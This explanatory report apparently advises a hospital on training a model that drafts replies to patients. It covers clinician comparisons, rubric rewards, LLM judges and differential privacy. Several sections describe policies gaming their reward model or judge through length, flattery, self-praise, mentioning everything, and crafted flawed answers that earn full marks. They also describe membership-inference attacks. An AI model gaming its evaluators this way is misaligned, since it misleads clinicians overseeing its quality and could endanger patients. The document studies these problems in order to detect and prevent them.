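The 100 steps are a guess based on Ye and Benton's runs, where the weaker proxies failed within a few hundred steps. The right number depends on how fast the hospital's policy changes. The hospital should save a copy of the policy every 50 steps so that it can return to an earlier version.

A program can check for some warning signs without taking any clinician time. For each saved copy of the policy, it can measure the average length of the drafts, the share that tell patients to phone the clinic, and how far the policy has moved from its original version. In one of Ye and Benton's story runs, quality collapsed suddenly because the stories became extremely long and switched languages, and a program could have caught both changes. If any of these measures jumps, the run should end early and the clinicians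 should check a copy from before the jump.

At each check, the clinicians compare two drafts for each of 50 messages, one from the new version and one from the best version so far, without knowing which is which. They also mark any draft they consider unsafe. If the two versions were equally good, the new one would win between 18 and 32 comparisons about 97% of the time, ignoring ties. Winning 33 or more is therefore good evidence of improvement, and the new version replaces the old one. Otherwise, the hospital keeps the old version. It should reject any new version that produces more unsafe drafts than the old one, however many comparisons it wins.

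The hospital also needs to know which drafts the reward model scored higher. If the new draft scored higher for 48 of the 50 messages but the clinicians preferred it for only 22, the policy has probably been exploiting the reward model, and the comments should show how. If both numbers are close to 25, the run may just have been too short to change much.

After each of the first two checks, the hospital trains a new reward model on all the verdicts so far, and the next run starts from the original policy. The hospital keeps the verdicts from the last check out of training so that they remain a fair test. Training should end when a run with a new reward model fails to beat the best version so far, or after the third run at the latest. Wolf and colleagues found little improvement beyond that point, and the hospital will have run out of hours.

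The checks can't show that the final policy is safe. Even if the clinicians find no unsafe drafts among the last 100, the true rate could be as high as 3%, or 60 unsafe drafts in 2,000 messages. A clinician should still approve every reply before it goes to a patient.

### When to retire old judgements

The hospital shouldn't discard verdicts just because they are old or because the policy no longer writes such drafts. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by keeping everything, and a pair that counts against the ibuprofen mistake is still useful if it keeps the policy from repeating it. If old pairs begin to outweigh new ones in training, the hospital can give the old ones less weight.

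When medical advice or the hospital's own rules change, some verdicts may no longer be correct. The provenance records show which pairs must be removed or judged again before the next training run. Standards can also change gradually without any announcement. To check for this, the clinicians could judge 50 old pairs again every year without seeing their earlier verdicts, which would take five hours. If they reverse many more verdicts than they did on the repeated items in the original project, the older verdicts need review.

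A reward model will usually need replacing sooner than the judgements behind it. When the hospital adopts a new policy, clinicians can check the reward model by comparing two of the new policy's drafts for each of 100 messages. With one clinician per message, this takes 10 hours. If the reward model agreed with clinicians on 75% of pairs from the old policy but agrees on only 55% of the new pairs, the hospital should stop using it. A check this small would miss a drop of three or four points, which is the size of many of the drops that Singh and colleagues measured, so the hospital should add the 100 new verdicts to the pool and train a new reward model even if the old one passes.

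## Turning expert criteria into scored rewards

The clinicians' 48 rubrics can score drafts without a reward model. An LLM judge decides which criteria a draft meets, then a program adds up the weights of those criteria and divides by the total weight.

### Scoring two replies

Suppose the policy drafts two replies to Maria's question about ibuprofen:

- Reply A: "Please don't take ibuprofen with warfarin, because the combination can cause serious bleeding. Try resting the knee and using an ice pack."
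- Reply B: "Have you noticed any unusual bruising or bleeding? Paracetamol often helps a sore knee, and you can add ibuprofen if it isn't enough."

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Asks about signs of bleeding | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Names a safer painkiller | 2 | Not met | Met |
| **Score** | 10 | 5/10 = 0.5 | (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5 |

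Reply A is incomplete but safe, while reply B could put Maria in hospital, yet they get the same score. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the policy writes several drafts for one message, and training makes the drafts that score above the group's average more likely. Because A and B have the same score, training gives them the same push and does not favour A.

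The easiest fix is to give the warning more weight than the other criteria combined. With weights of 6, 3 and 2, reply A scores 0.55 and reply B scores 0.45.

The clinicians could also add a penalty of 5 points for telling the patient that she can take ibuprofen, but its effect depends on the formula. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a free software framework for rubric scoring, subtracts penalties from the points earned, divides by the total of the positive weights, and raises any negative score to zero. Reply A still gets 0.5 and reply B gets (5 − 5)/10 = 0. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead awards points for each mistake a reply avoids. Reply A then gets (5 + 5)/15 = 0.67 and reply B gets 5/15 = 0.33. A blank reply would also get 0.33, because it doesn't recommend ibuprofen. The subtracting formula seems better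 for the hospital, though further mistakes don't lower a score that has already reached zero.

### Scoring replies like exam papers

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, break such ties with a method from educational testing. Examiners know that some questions are harder than others, and that some are better at separating strong students from weak ones. Yazdani and colleagues treat each criterion as an exam question and estimate the draft's overall quality, z, from the whole pattern of passes and failures:

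P(draft meets the criterion) = Φ(a × (z − b))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The difficulty, b, is the quality, z, at which a draft has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply that chance rises with quality. If b is 0, a draft of quality 1 has a 98% chance of meeting a criterion with a = 2, but only a 69% chance with a = 0.5. A small neural network predicts a and b from the text of the message and the criterion, and training updates its predictions as new verdicts arrive. The reward is the value of z that best fits the verdicts, given the starting assumption that most drafts lie near zero.

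Here is what the method would do with Maria's two replies under two invented sets of values, with b = 0 throughout:

| Discrimination | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| All three criteria have a = 1 | −0.28 | +0.28 |
| Warning has a = 2, the others a = 0.5 | +0.22 | −0.22 |

The tie disappears in both cases, but in the first the dangerous reply wins. The method does not use the clinicians' weights, because it measures how much a verdict indicates about quality, not how much the criterion matters to a patient. It also assumes that all the criteria reflect one shared quality, which is doubtful because a reply can be both friendly and dangerous. The hospital should therefore fix its weights before trying anything this elaborate.

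The measured gain is also uncertain. With one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, the method raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points over ordinary point totals, averaged across four datasets. With two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Yazdani and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance could explain some of the 1.7 points. The results also depend on a language model's judgement of which criteria the replies met.

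The method may be more useful for saving computing time, because it can check only the criteria that would reveal most about the current drafts. Policies trained with half of the criteria checked scored within 0.1 points of those trained on ordinary totals of all the criteria. Checking half also shortened each training step by about a quarter on the two datasets where Yazdani and colleagues timed it.

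### Separate verdicts or one overall rating

The judge can score each criterion separately, or it can read the whole rubric and give the draft a single rating. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared both approaches in *Rubrics as Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. Language models wrote a rubric for each question from a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, was the judge. When criteria were scored separately, essential ones had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9.

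The overall rating gave the best results. In relative terms, it beat a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test. Gunjal and colleagues say that fixed weights give more control but can be brittle.

They also trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. All the rubric methods in this table used one overall rating:

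| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues claim that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat rating against a reference answer, but the gap is only 0.3 points. More usefully, they found that model-written rubrics did about as well as physicians' rubrics when the model had a good answer to work from. A clinician could write an ideal reply, let a model turn it into criteria, and correct the criteria, which might take much less than 90 minutes. In *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians also revise rubrics drafted by a model.

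The main weakness of these experiments is that GPT-4o-mini judged the policies both during training and on HealthBench. Some of the gain may come from the policies learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The multiple-choice test doesn't have this problem, but the gain there was much smaller.

Weights made little difference in another of their tests, where policies scored 37.2% with the full rubrics and 38.8% with rubrics that had no importance labels. But an average over 1,000 conversations can hide a few dangerous ties like Maria's. Even if an overall rating trains a slightly better policy, the hospital should score each criterion separately so that it can see which one a draft failed and check whether the judge was right.

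### How well judges agree with physicians

HealthBench is the best-known large set of physician-written criteria. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries and published it in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*). The conversations came from language models and from people trying to make models fail, so OpenAI didn't need patients' records. Each conversation has its own rubric, which might list facts to include or jargon to avoid (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025).

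GPT-4.1 applies the rubrics. OpenAI found that it agreed with physicians about as much as physicians agreed with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. OpenAI measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A judge that always answers "met" can't score above 0.5, however common that verdict is. OpenAI reported 0.709 for GPT-4.1, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports 0.707 from repeating the test on a sample of 3,000 replies.

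Those tests cover only 34 criteria that many conversations share, for which physicians supplied 60,896 grades on 29,511 replies. Most criteria apply to a single conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, and 85% of the criteria it needed were specific to one conversation. The physicians' grades don't show how well GPT-4.1 applies these specific criteria. It may do better on "mentions a dose of 500 mg" than on "seeks enough context", or worse if a criterion requires medical knowledge.

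Two newer benchmarks involve more checking by physicians. HealthBench Professional uses real conversations between clinicians and models, and at least three physicians reviewed each example over three phases, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, had separate groups of 90 and 45 physicians apply the same criteria to the same answers, which gave 82,500 matched decisions per group. Its own judge model averaged 0.826, but this doesn't show that it is a better judge than GPT-4.1, because the criteria and answers were different.

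The physicians in *ClinConsensus* agreed more about some models' answers than about others'. Macro-F1 between the groups fell below 0.6 in only 5–7% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but in more than 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. If expert agreement depends this much on which model wrote the answer, the hospital can't assume that its judge's test results on this year's policy will apply to next year's.

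### Juries of models

A jury of several judges can vote on each criterion. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) combines such juries with an "evaluation contract", a file that fixes in advance how to grade a task. It contains the task, any reference documents, the criteria and their weights, and the passing score. For each criterion, it specifies whether a program checks for an exact answer or a jury votes. In a jury vote, a criterion passes only with a strict majority, and the system stores every vote. Because the contract doesn't change, the hospital could use it to compare this year's policy with next year's on equal terms.

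Looram and colleagues tested whether cheap juries could replace expensive ones. Four leading models attempted 75 tasks, mostly in science and mathematics. A jury of five large open models and a jury of five small ones (4 to 8 billion parameters) then graded the same work.

| Average over the four models' work | Large jury | Small jury |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 73% | 37% |
| One judge dissents | 18% | 32% |
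| Three against two | 9% | 31% |
| Cost per criterion | $0.064 | $0.0019 |

The small and large juries agreed on 84% of criteria on average, ranging from 76% to 90% depending on which model's work they graded. Many of their disagreements didn't affect the total scores, and both juries gave the same score to 70–87% of tasks. But the small jury gave Gemini 3.1 Pro's work 37.3% overall, while the large jury gave it 49.6%. The small jury costs 97% less according to the paper's detailed results, though the abstract implies 94–96%.

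At these prices, checking five criteria on each of 16,000 drafts would cost the hospital about $5,100 with the large jury and $150 with the small one. Using the small jury first and the large one only for three-to-two splits would cost about a third as much as always using the large jury, but it would miss any mistakes on which the small models agree. All ten models are open, so the hospital could run them on its own machines if it had enough computing power, though its costs would differ.

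None of these figures measure agreement with experts. Looram and colleagues collected no human grades, and they say they can't tell which jury is right when the two disagree. In one of their examples, a task asked for an explicit evaluation of a mathematical object, but the criterion required a proof about an item called Y, which the task never mentioned. All five large models failed the answer, one of them partly because the answer used a different Greek letter. The answer may have deserved to fail, since it mostly restated definitions. But five models can also agree because they all apply a bad criterion literally, and a mathematician might have rejected the criterion instead.

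### What happens during training

A judge accurate enough for a benchmark may not be accurate enough for training, because training keeps changing the policy in whatever direction raises its score.

Rao and Callison-Burch tried rubric rewards on a small scale. They took 402 prompts, each with detailed instructions and about seven expert-written criteria, and trained Qwen3-4B on four fifths of them with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. The judge cost about $12 for 50 training steps. The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the fourth and fifth. The fall wasn't over-optimisation, because the score that dropped was the one the policy was being trained to raise.

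They kept the version from step 25, which scored highest on 81 prompts held out of training, at 0.795 compared with 0.756 before training. But they chose the version and measured its gain on the same prompts, which tends to exaggerate the gain. When they generated fresh answers from the original and step-25 versions and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the gain shrank to 0.023, which could easily be chance. Both the answers and the judge had changed, so this doesn't show whether the policy had learned to score well with Gemini in particular. The largest gains were in style, phrasing and format, while some factual criteria remained unmet.

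Mahmoud and colleagues tested more directly whether policies exploit their judges. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they calculated what share of the criteria newly credited by the judge a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
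| Agreement with the panel on medical criteria before training | 83% | 92% |
| New medical credit that the panel rejected | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| New science credit that the panel rejected | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The gap was nine points before training and grew much larger during it. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which is another reason to be cautious about their results. The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, is an open model, so the hospital could run it without sending any records outside.

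The judges made three kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. Suppose a criterion reads "Warns against ibuprofen and explains the risk of bleeding". A judge might give credit to a draft that warns but doesn't explain, treat the warning as implied when the draft never states it, or accept something related, such as general advice to be careful with painkillers. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake as the weak one, but about a seventh as many.

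A strong judge doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. Even after training with the strong judge, models grading with the rubric preferred the trained policy, but models grading without it preferred the original. The trained policy's answers covered more points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the gains came from criteria that reward a reply for mentioning something, which a policy can meet by mentioning everything. The hospital's rubric therefore needs criteria about what to leave out. About 30% of the HealthBench criteria in *Does the Citation Matter?* describe content to avoid, compared with 13% in Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics.

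### Recovering criteria from stored judgements

The clinicians' 2,400 choices also reflect standards that nobody wrote down. In March 2026, OpenAI researchers described a way to recover such standards from a reward model. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, call it ARGO, and it repeats four steps:

1. A language model writes many candidate rubrics.
2. An LLM judge uses each rubric to compare pairs of answers, and a program measures how closely its preferences match the reward model's.
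3. Reinforcement learning makes the rubric-writing model more likely to produce rubrics like those that matched best.
4. The results of earlier attempts go into the prompt for the next round.

The program compares probabilities as well as winners. If the reward model gives the first answer a 73% chance of being preferred, the best rubric would lead the judge to give it about 73% too.

Sodhi and colleagues applied this to reward models trained on two populations. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, while population B consisted of experts in OpenAI's policies, not in medicine or law. Population A's recovered rubric put relevance and concrete results above accuracy, and rewarded usable content "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. It favoured a confident tone and answers that accepted the user's premise, and it penalised caution. Population B's rubric emphasised following instructions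 and getting facts right, and penalised invented details and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email. The two groups judged different prompts and answers, so differences between the people don't explain all of the differences between the rubrics.

A preference for accepting the user's premise would be dangerous for Maria if her message had assumed that ibuprofen was safe. If ARGO found this preference in the hospital's reward model, the clinicians could add messages with false assumptions to the next round of comparisons. They couldn't rely on deleting the line from the recovered rubric, because Sodhi and colleagues say it is unclear how reliably such edits remove an unwanted preference from a policy trained with the edited rubric.

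They also found that rubrics learned from population A's reward model reached about 76% accuracy, while rubrics learned from the users' original choices reached about 64%. They attribute the gap to the reward model smoothing out noise in individual choices. But they don't make clear whether they tested both sets of rubrics against the same labels. If they tested each set against the kind of labels it was learned from, part of the gap only means that a reward model is more predictable than a person. Either way, the result doesn't show that a recovered rubric agrees with experts 76% of the time.

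Findeis (2026), in *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, built Feedback Forensics, a toolkit for detecting which traits of style, tone and character people's choices encourage. It extends his earlier work on Inverse Constitutional AI, which searches for written principles that would explain a set of judgements. The toolkit can compare the traits that experts, non-experts and language models reward.

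The hospital could do a simple version itself. An LLM marks which draft in each pair is warmer, longer or more cautious, and a program counts how often the clinicians chose it. If they chose the warmer draft for 744 of 1,200 messages, or 62%, the margin of error is about three points, so the preference is unlikely to be due to chance. The warmer drafts may also have been safer, however, so warmth may not explain the choice. The hospital could check by repeating the count on pairs in which the clinicians considered both drafts safe.

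### Which criteria carry over

Some criteria apply to every message, while others are useful only once:

| Criterion | Where the hospital can reuse it |
|---|---|
| Doesn't state anything that the record doesn't support | Every reply, and probably discharge summaries |
| Uses words that a patient would understand | Replies to patients, but not notes to colleagues |
| If the patient takes a blood thinner, warns against ibuprofen | Every question about painkillers, until medical advice changes |
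| Tells the patient to phone the clinic only if there is a warning sign | This hospital, while the committee's decision stands |
| Mentions that her kidney function fell in March | Maria's message only |

The hospital can make the last criterion reusable by turning it into a general rule, as with the clinician's comment on the same point.

General criteria aren't enough on their own. Gunjal and colleagues applied one fixed list to every question, with items such as "response is concise". This worked less well than writing a rubric for each question, because the list missed what particular questions required. HealthBench combines its 34 shared criteria with thousands of specific ones. *ClinAlign* extracts general principles from rubrics that physicians have revised, then has a model turn the relevant ones into criteria for a new question. The hospital could use this approach for messages that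 none of its 48 rubrics cover, with a clinician checking a sample of the results.

The wording of a criterion can matter as much as its content. Shan and Shao note that yes-or-no criteria are easy to add up but coarse, while descriptions of several quality levels capture more. "Warns against ibuprofen" suits a yes-or-no verdict, but "explains the risk clearly" may need three levels, each with an example, or judges will disagree about what counts as clear.

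### Testing a rubric

The hospital should test each rubric before training and keep testing it while the policy changes. These are the main signs of trouble:

| Sign | Test |
|---|---|
| Vague criterion | Two clinicians apply it separately to the same drafts |
| Overlapping criteria | Someone tries to write a draft that meets one and fails the other |
| Easily gamed criterion | Someone tries to write a bad draft that gets full marks |
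| Judge that lacks expertise | A clinician changes one important detail in a good draft and checks whether the score falls |

When verdicts differ, who disagrees shows what needs fixing. If two clinicians disagree about whether a draft "shows appropriate caution", the criterion is too vague, and a better judge won't help. If the clinicians agree with each other but not with the judge, the judge needs fixing.

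If the judge gives the criteria "asks about bruising" and "asks about signs of bleeding" the same verdict on 196 of 200 drafts, a draft may be earning points twice for a single question. Some pairs match only because nearly every draft meets both criteria, so the hospital also needs a draft written to meet one criterion but not the other. If nobody can write one, the clinicians should merge the criteria.

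Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) automated the search for bad answers that get full marks in *Rubric Armor*. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw, another confirms the flaw, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. This repeats for up to seven rounds. In one example, a rubric that asked only for the capital of France gave full marks to an answer that placed Paris in Asia. The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best rival method. For Maria's original rubric, the first model might write "Avoid ibuprofen with warfarin, watch for bleeding, take paracetamol, and stop your warfarin until the knee is better". If the judge counts "watch for bleeding" as a question, this answer gets full marks, although stopping warfarin could cause a stroke.

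An attacker can't anticipate every trick that a policy will discover over hundreds of training steps. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length as known ways to get a higher score from a judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests for such tricks by having a stronger judge from a different model family regrade the policy's answers every 20 steps. A constant gap between the two judges' scores may only mean one judge is stricter, but a growing gap suggests that the policy is exploiting the training judge.

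Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrank as the policy learned what the rubric required. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training judge's scores continued to rise.

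A clinician could test the judge's medical knowledge by replacing "paracetamol" with "naproxen" in a good reply to Maria. Naproxen carries much the same bleeding risk as ibuprofen, so the judge should no longer give credit for "names a safer painkiller". If it does, the clinician can write the missing knowledge into the criterion: "Names paracetamol, and doesn't suggest aspirin, naproxen or another anti-inflammatory."

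Showing the judge graded examples can also help. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test on university chemistry answers, Gemini 3 Flash matched the human graders on 78.0% of decisions, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. An older, much smaller model that other researchers had trained on the graders' decisions reached 86.8%. A hospital with enough graded drafts might therefore do better to train its own judge.

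Reading the 90 split verdicts left seven of the hours set aside for second reviews and appeals. If grading a draft takes seven minutes, the clinicians can use that time to grade 60 drafts on five criteria each, which gives 300 verdicts to compare with the judge's. If the judge matches 270, its agreement is 90%, with a margin of error of at least three points. The hospital should count undeserved credit separately from missed credit, because the policy will learn to repeat whatever earns undeserved credit. At least half of the 60 drafts should come from later in training, when the policy has had time to learn to exploit the judge's errors.

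## Limiting what the trained model reveals

The hospital now has a reward model, a set of tested rubrics and a policy trained with them. The messages and verdicts are still on its own servers, but training has left traces of them in the models, and anyone who can use the models may be able to recover some of those traces.

### How private material gets out

The most obvious leak is repeated text. Suppose the cleaning missed Maria's surname and the clinician's preferred draft began "Dear Mrs Kowalska". Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes that draft more likely, token by token, so the policy might later put Maria's name in a draft for another patient. A reward model can't repeat text because it only outputs a number. But someone who can use it to score texts could try "her kidney function dropped in March", then the same sentence with every other month, to see whether one scores unusually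 high.

Membership inference means testing whether a particular record was used in training. An attacker who has a copy of Maria's message compares the probability the policy assigns to it with the probabilities it assigns to similar messages he has made up. If hers is unusually high, he concludes that the hospital trained on her message. This can reveal something new even though he already has the text. For example, if a project used only messages from an HIV clinic, being in the data would reveal a diagnosis.

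A trained model can also reveal an expert's judgements. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues measured this in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) using three public datasets: 161,000 pairs of chatbot replies collected by Anthropic, 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general collection. Their attacker knew the prompt and both answers, and used scores from the trained model to guess which answer the dataset recorded as preferred.

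Such an attacker will often be right without any leak, because some answers are plainly better and the model has learned what people like. Jiang and colleagues therefore subtracted both effects from the attacker's accuracy. In a hypothetical example, the attacker judges 55% of pairs correctly before training, and afterwards 75% of the pairs used in training and 67% of other pairs. Accuracy rises by 20 points on the training pairs and 12 on the others, so memorisation accounts for the 8-point difference. In the real test, ordinary DPO gave the attacker an advantage of 7.4 to 9.8 points.

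That is a lot for a training run that used each pair only once. The attack was also a simple sanity check, so a determined attacker might do better. Jiang and colleagues also cite more specialised work, including a membership inference attack on preference data by Feng and colleagues (2025) and research by Barbero and colleagues (2025) on extracting such data from open models.

### What differential privacy promises

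A leak test covers only the attacks that somebody thought of. Differential privacy limits all of them at once, by adding randomness to training so that no single entry in the data has much effect on the result. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one entry, and any set of results E:

P(M(D) is in E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in E) + δ

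For example, E could be "the reward model gives the March sentence the highest score of the twelve". If ε is 0.1, δ is zero, and E happens in 10% of training runs without Maria's record, it can happen in at most about 11% of runs with it. δ allows for a small chance that the limit fails, and researchers often set it to 1 in 100,000.

When δ is zero, the definition also limits what an attacker can learn. Seeing the model can multiply his odds by at most e^ε. If he begins by thinking that a clinician was equally likely to have chosen either draft, this is the most confident he can become:

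| ε | Greatest possible confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

An ε of 8 therefore promises very little on paper, although real attacks may fall well short of the limit.

If a hospital trains several models on the same entry, the values of ε add up and count against its privacy budget. Once it has a private result, it can use that result in any way without using more of the budget, as long as it doesn't go back to the private data.

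Differential privacy doesn't hide overall patterns in the data. If all 12 clinicians reject ibuprofen for patients on blood thinners, the model should learn this, and anyone can then guess what clinician C07 thinks. Differential privacy guarantees only that the guess would have been almost as good if her verdict had been left out of the training data.

### What counts as one entry

The definition leaves open what an "entry" is, and a guarantee can look strong while protecting the wrong thing.

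| Entry | What it protects | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| One choice (label privacy) | Which draft a clinician preferred for one message | The patient's text, and the clinician's habits over many choices |
| One record (message, drafts and choice) | The text and the choice together | Patients with several records, and clinicians' habits |
| All of one clinician's choices | Her habits as well as each choice | The patient's text |
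| All of one patient's records | Everything she wrote and every verdict on it | Clinicians' habits |

Label privacy makes sense when the text is already public, as Reddit posts are. Jiang and colleagues use it, but say it isn't enough if the prompts or answers are sensitive. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, protect the whole record instead. They give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area with early-onset Parkinson's disease who asks about changing his medication. Those facts could identify him even though his message doesn't include his name.

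Protecting each whole record can still leave too little protection for a patient who has several. Three clinicians judged the same drafts for each of 300 messages, so each of those patients has three records. The hospital also trains three reward models, one before each run, and uses the early records in all of them. If training each reward model has an ε of 1 per record, simple addition gives a patient with three early records a total ε of 3 × 3 = 9. More careful accounting can lower that figure, but the hospital would do better to treat everything from one patient as a single entry from the start.

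### Randomised response

The simplest way to protect a choice is to reverse it at random some of the time, a method Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. Before a choice reaches the people training the model, a program keeps it with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 1) and otherwise reverses it. When ε is 1, the probabilities of keeping and reversing it are 0.73 and 0.27. A stored choice for the warning is then 0.73 / 0.27 = 2.7 times as likely if the clinician preferred the warning as if they didn't, and 2.7 is e^1, the largest ratio the definition allows.

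Nobody can tell whether a particular verdict is real, but the hospital can still recover the overall pattern. Suppose the clinicians chose the warmer draft 62% of the time. After the flips, the stored verdicts favour it about 55.5% of the time. The hospital knows how often the program flips, so it can work back to 62%. The trouble is that the preference now stands only 5.5 points above an even split instead of 12, while the random variation is as large as before. Measuring it with the same precision requires about 4.7 times as many choices:

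| ε | Choices kept | Choices needed for the same precision | What the hospital's 2,400 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 16.7 times as many | 144 |
| 1 | 73% | 4.7 times as many | 513 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.7 times as many | 1,392 |

The clinicians would have to make about 11,200 choices to offset the loss at an ε of 1. At six minutes each, that would take 1,120 hours, nearly twice the whole budget.

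Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, trained a reward model on 38,821 choices flipped in this way. Their training allows for the flips. Where an ordinary reward model gives a 73% chance that the clinician prefers the warning, theirs gives a 0.73 × 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.27 = 61% chance that the stored verdict favours it. They then used the reward model to train a policy with one billion parameters:

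| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.8% |
| Private, ε = 0.1 | 53.0% |
| Private, ε = 0.5 | 55.4% |
| Private, ε = 2 | 60.7% |
| Ordinary DPO | 70.4% |

If these figures were calculated from all 2,313 test pairs, each has a margin of error of about two points, so the small gain at an ε of 0.5 could be chance. Only the result at an ε of 2 is clearly better than not training. Wu and colleagues don't report results for their method without the flips, so some of the gap from DPO may come from the method rather than from privacy.

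Randomised response lets the hospital reuse judgements without further loss of privacy. The hospital randomises each verdict once, stores the result, and can then train on that copy as often as it likes. If it randomised the verdicts afresh for each run, an attacker who saw enough versions could average out the random flips.

The people training the model also never see a real choice, so clinicians don't have to trust them. This works only if the trainers don't get the comments, because a comment like "Right, and her kidney function dropped" reveals the verdict whatever the program did to the label.

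The protection also weakens with every judgement a clinician makes. In the worst case the ε values add up, so someone who made 500 judgements at an ε of 1 each has a total of 500, and each of the hospital's clinicians, who made 250, has a total of 250. At such values the formula gives no meaningful guarantee about a clinician's general habits. None of this protects Maria, because her message goes into training unchanged.

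### Correcting for the flips

In DPO, flipped verdicts can also make the policy stop learning from a pair too soon if nobody corrects for them. Suppose the policy already implies a 73% chance that the clinician prefers the warning in the ibuprofen pair. As with a reward model, training pushes towards the warning with a strength of 0.27 if the stored verdict agrees, and away from it with a strength of 0.73 if the program has flipped the verdict. At an ε of 1, the program flips 27% of verdicts, so the average push is 0.73 × 0.27 − 0.27 × 0.73 = 0. On average, training therefore leaves the 73% unchanged, although it should rise.

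Jiang and colleagues' method, PrivDPO, adjusts the strength of each push so that the average stays the same as without privacy. It pushes towards the warning with strength 0.85 in 73% of cases and away from it with strength 1.31 in the other 27%, for an average of 0.27 towards the warning. If the clinician had preferred the other draft, the same two pushes would be possible with their probabilities swapped, so an attacker who sees one of them can't be sure which draft she chose.

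This worked much better than flipping alone. On the Anthropic conversations with an ε of 1, three models of about three billion parameters ranked the preferred answer higher on 60–65% of test pairs, only 1.2 to 2.7 points below ordinary DPO. At an ε of 0.5 the gap was just over five points, and GPT-4.1 preferred the private models' answers to ordinary DPO's in 40–49% of comparisons. The attacker's advantage from memorisation fell below one point on all three datasets.

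PrivDPO draws new random numbers each time it uses a pair, so three passes over the data at an ε of 1 add up to an ε of 3. The hospital could avoid this by combining the two ideas, so that a program randomises each verdict once, stores the result and applies the correction during training. This can produce the same pair of pushes with the same probabilities, and further passes don't increase ε. However, the same wrong verdicts come back in every pass, so the policy may memorise them. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this combination, since their version of randomised response left out the correction.

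Jiang and colleagues also point out that developers often prepare a model for DPO by training it to imitate the preferred answers, which can leak information about the real choices before any protection begins. They trained on both answers equally at this stage, so this step revealed nothing about which one was preferred.

All of their results depend on large datasets. The Anthropic set has 67 times as many pairs as the hospital's, and the extra randomness does more damage when there are fewer pairs to average it out.

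### Training with clipped and noisy updates

Protecting the patient's text requires a different approach, because nobody can flip a message. The usual one is private gradient training. For each record, the training program calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that says how to change each of the model's weights to fit that record better. Private training then adds three steps:

1. It clips each gradient to a maximum length. If the maximum is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). An unusual message can then change the model only as much as any other.
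2. It averages the clipped gradients in a batch and adds random noise, large enough to hide whether any one record was there.
3. It keeps an account of the privacy spent at every step and stops when the budget runs out.

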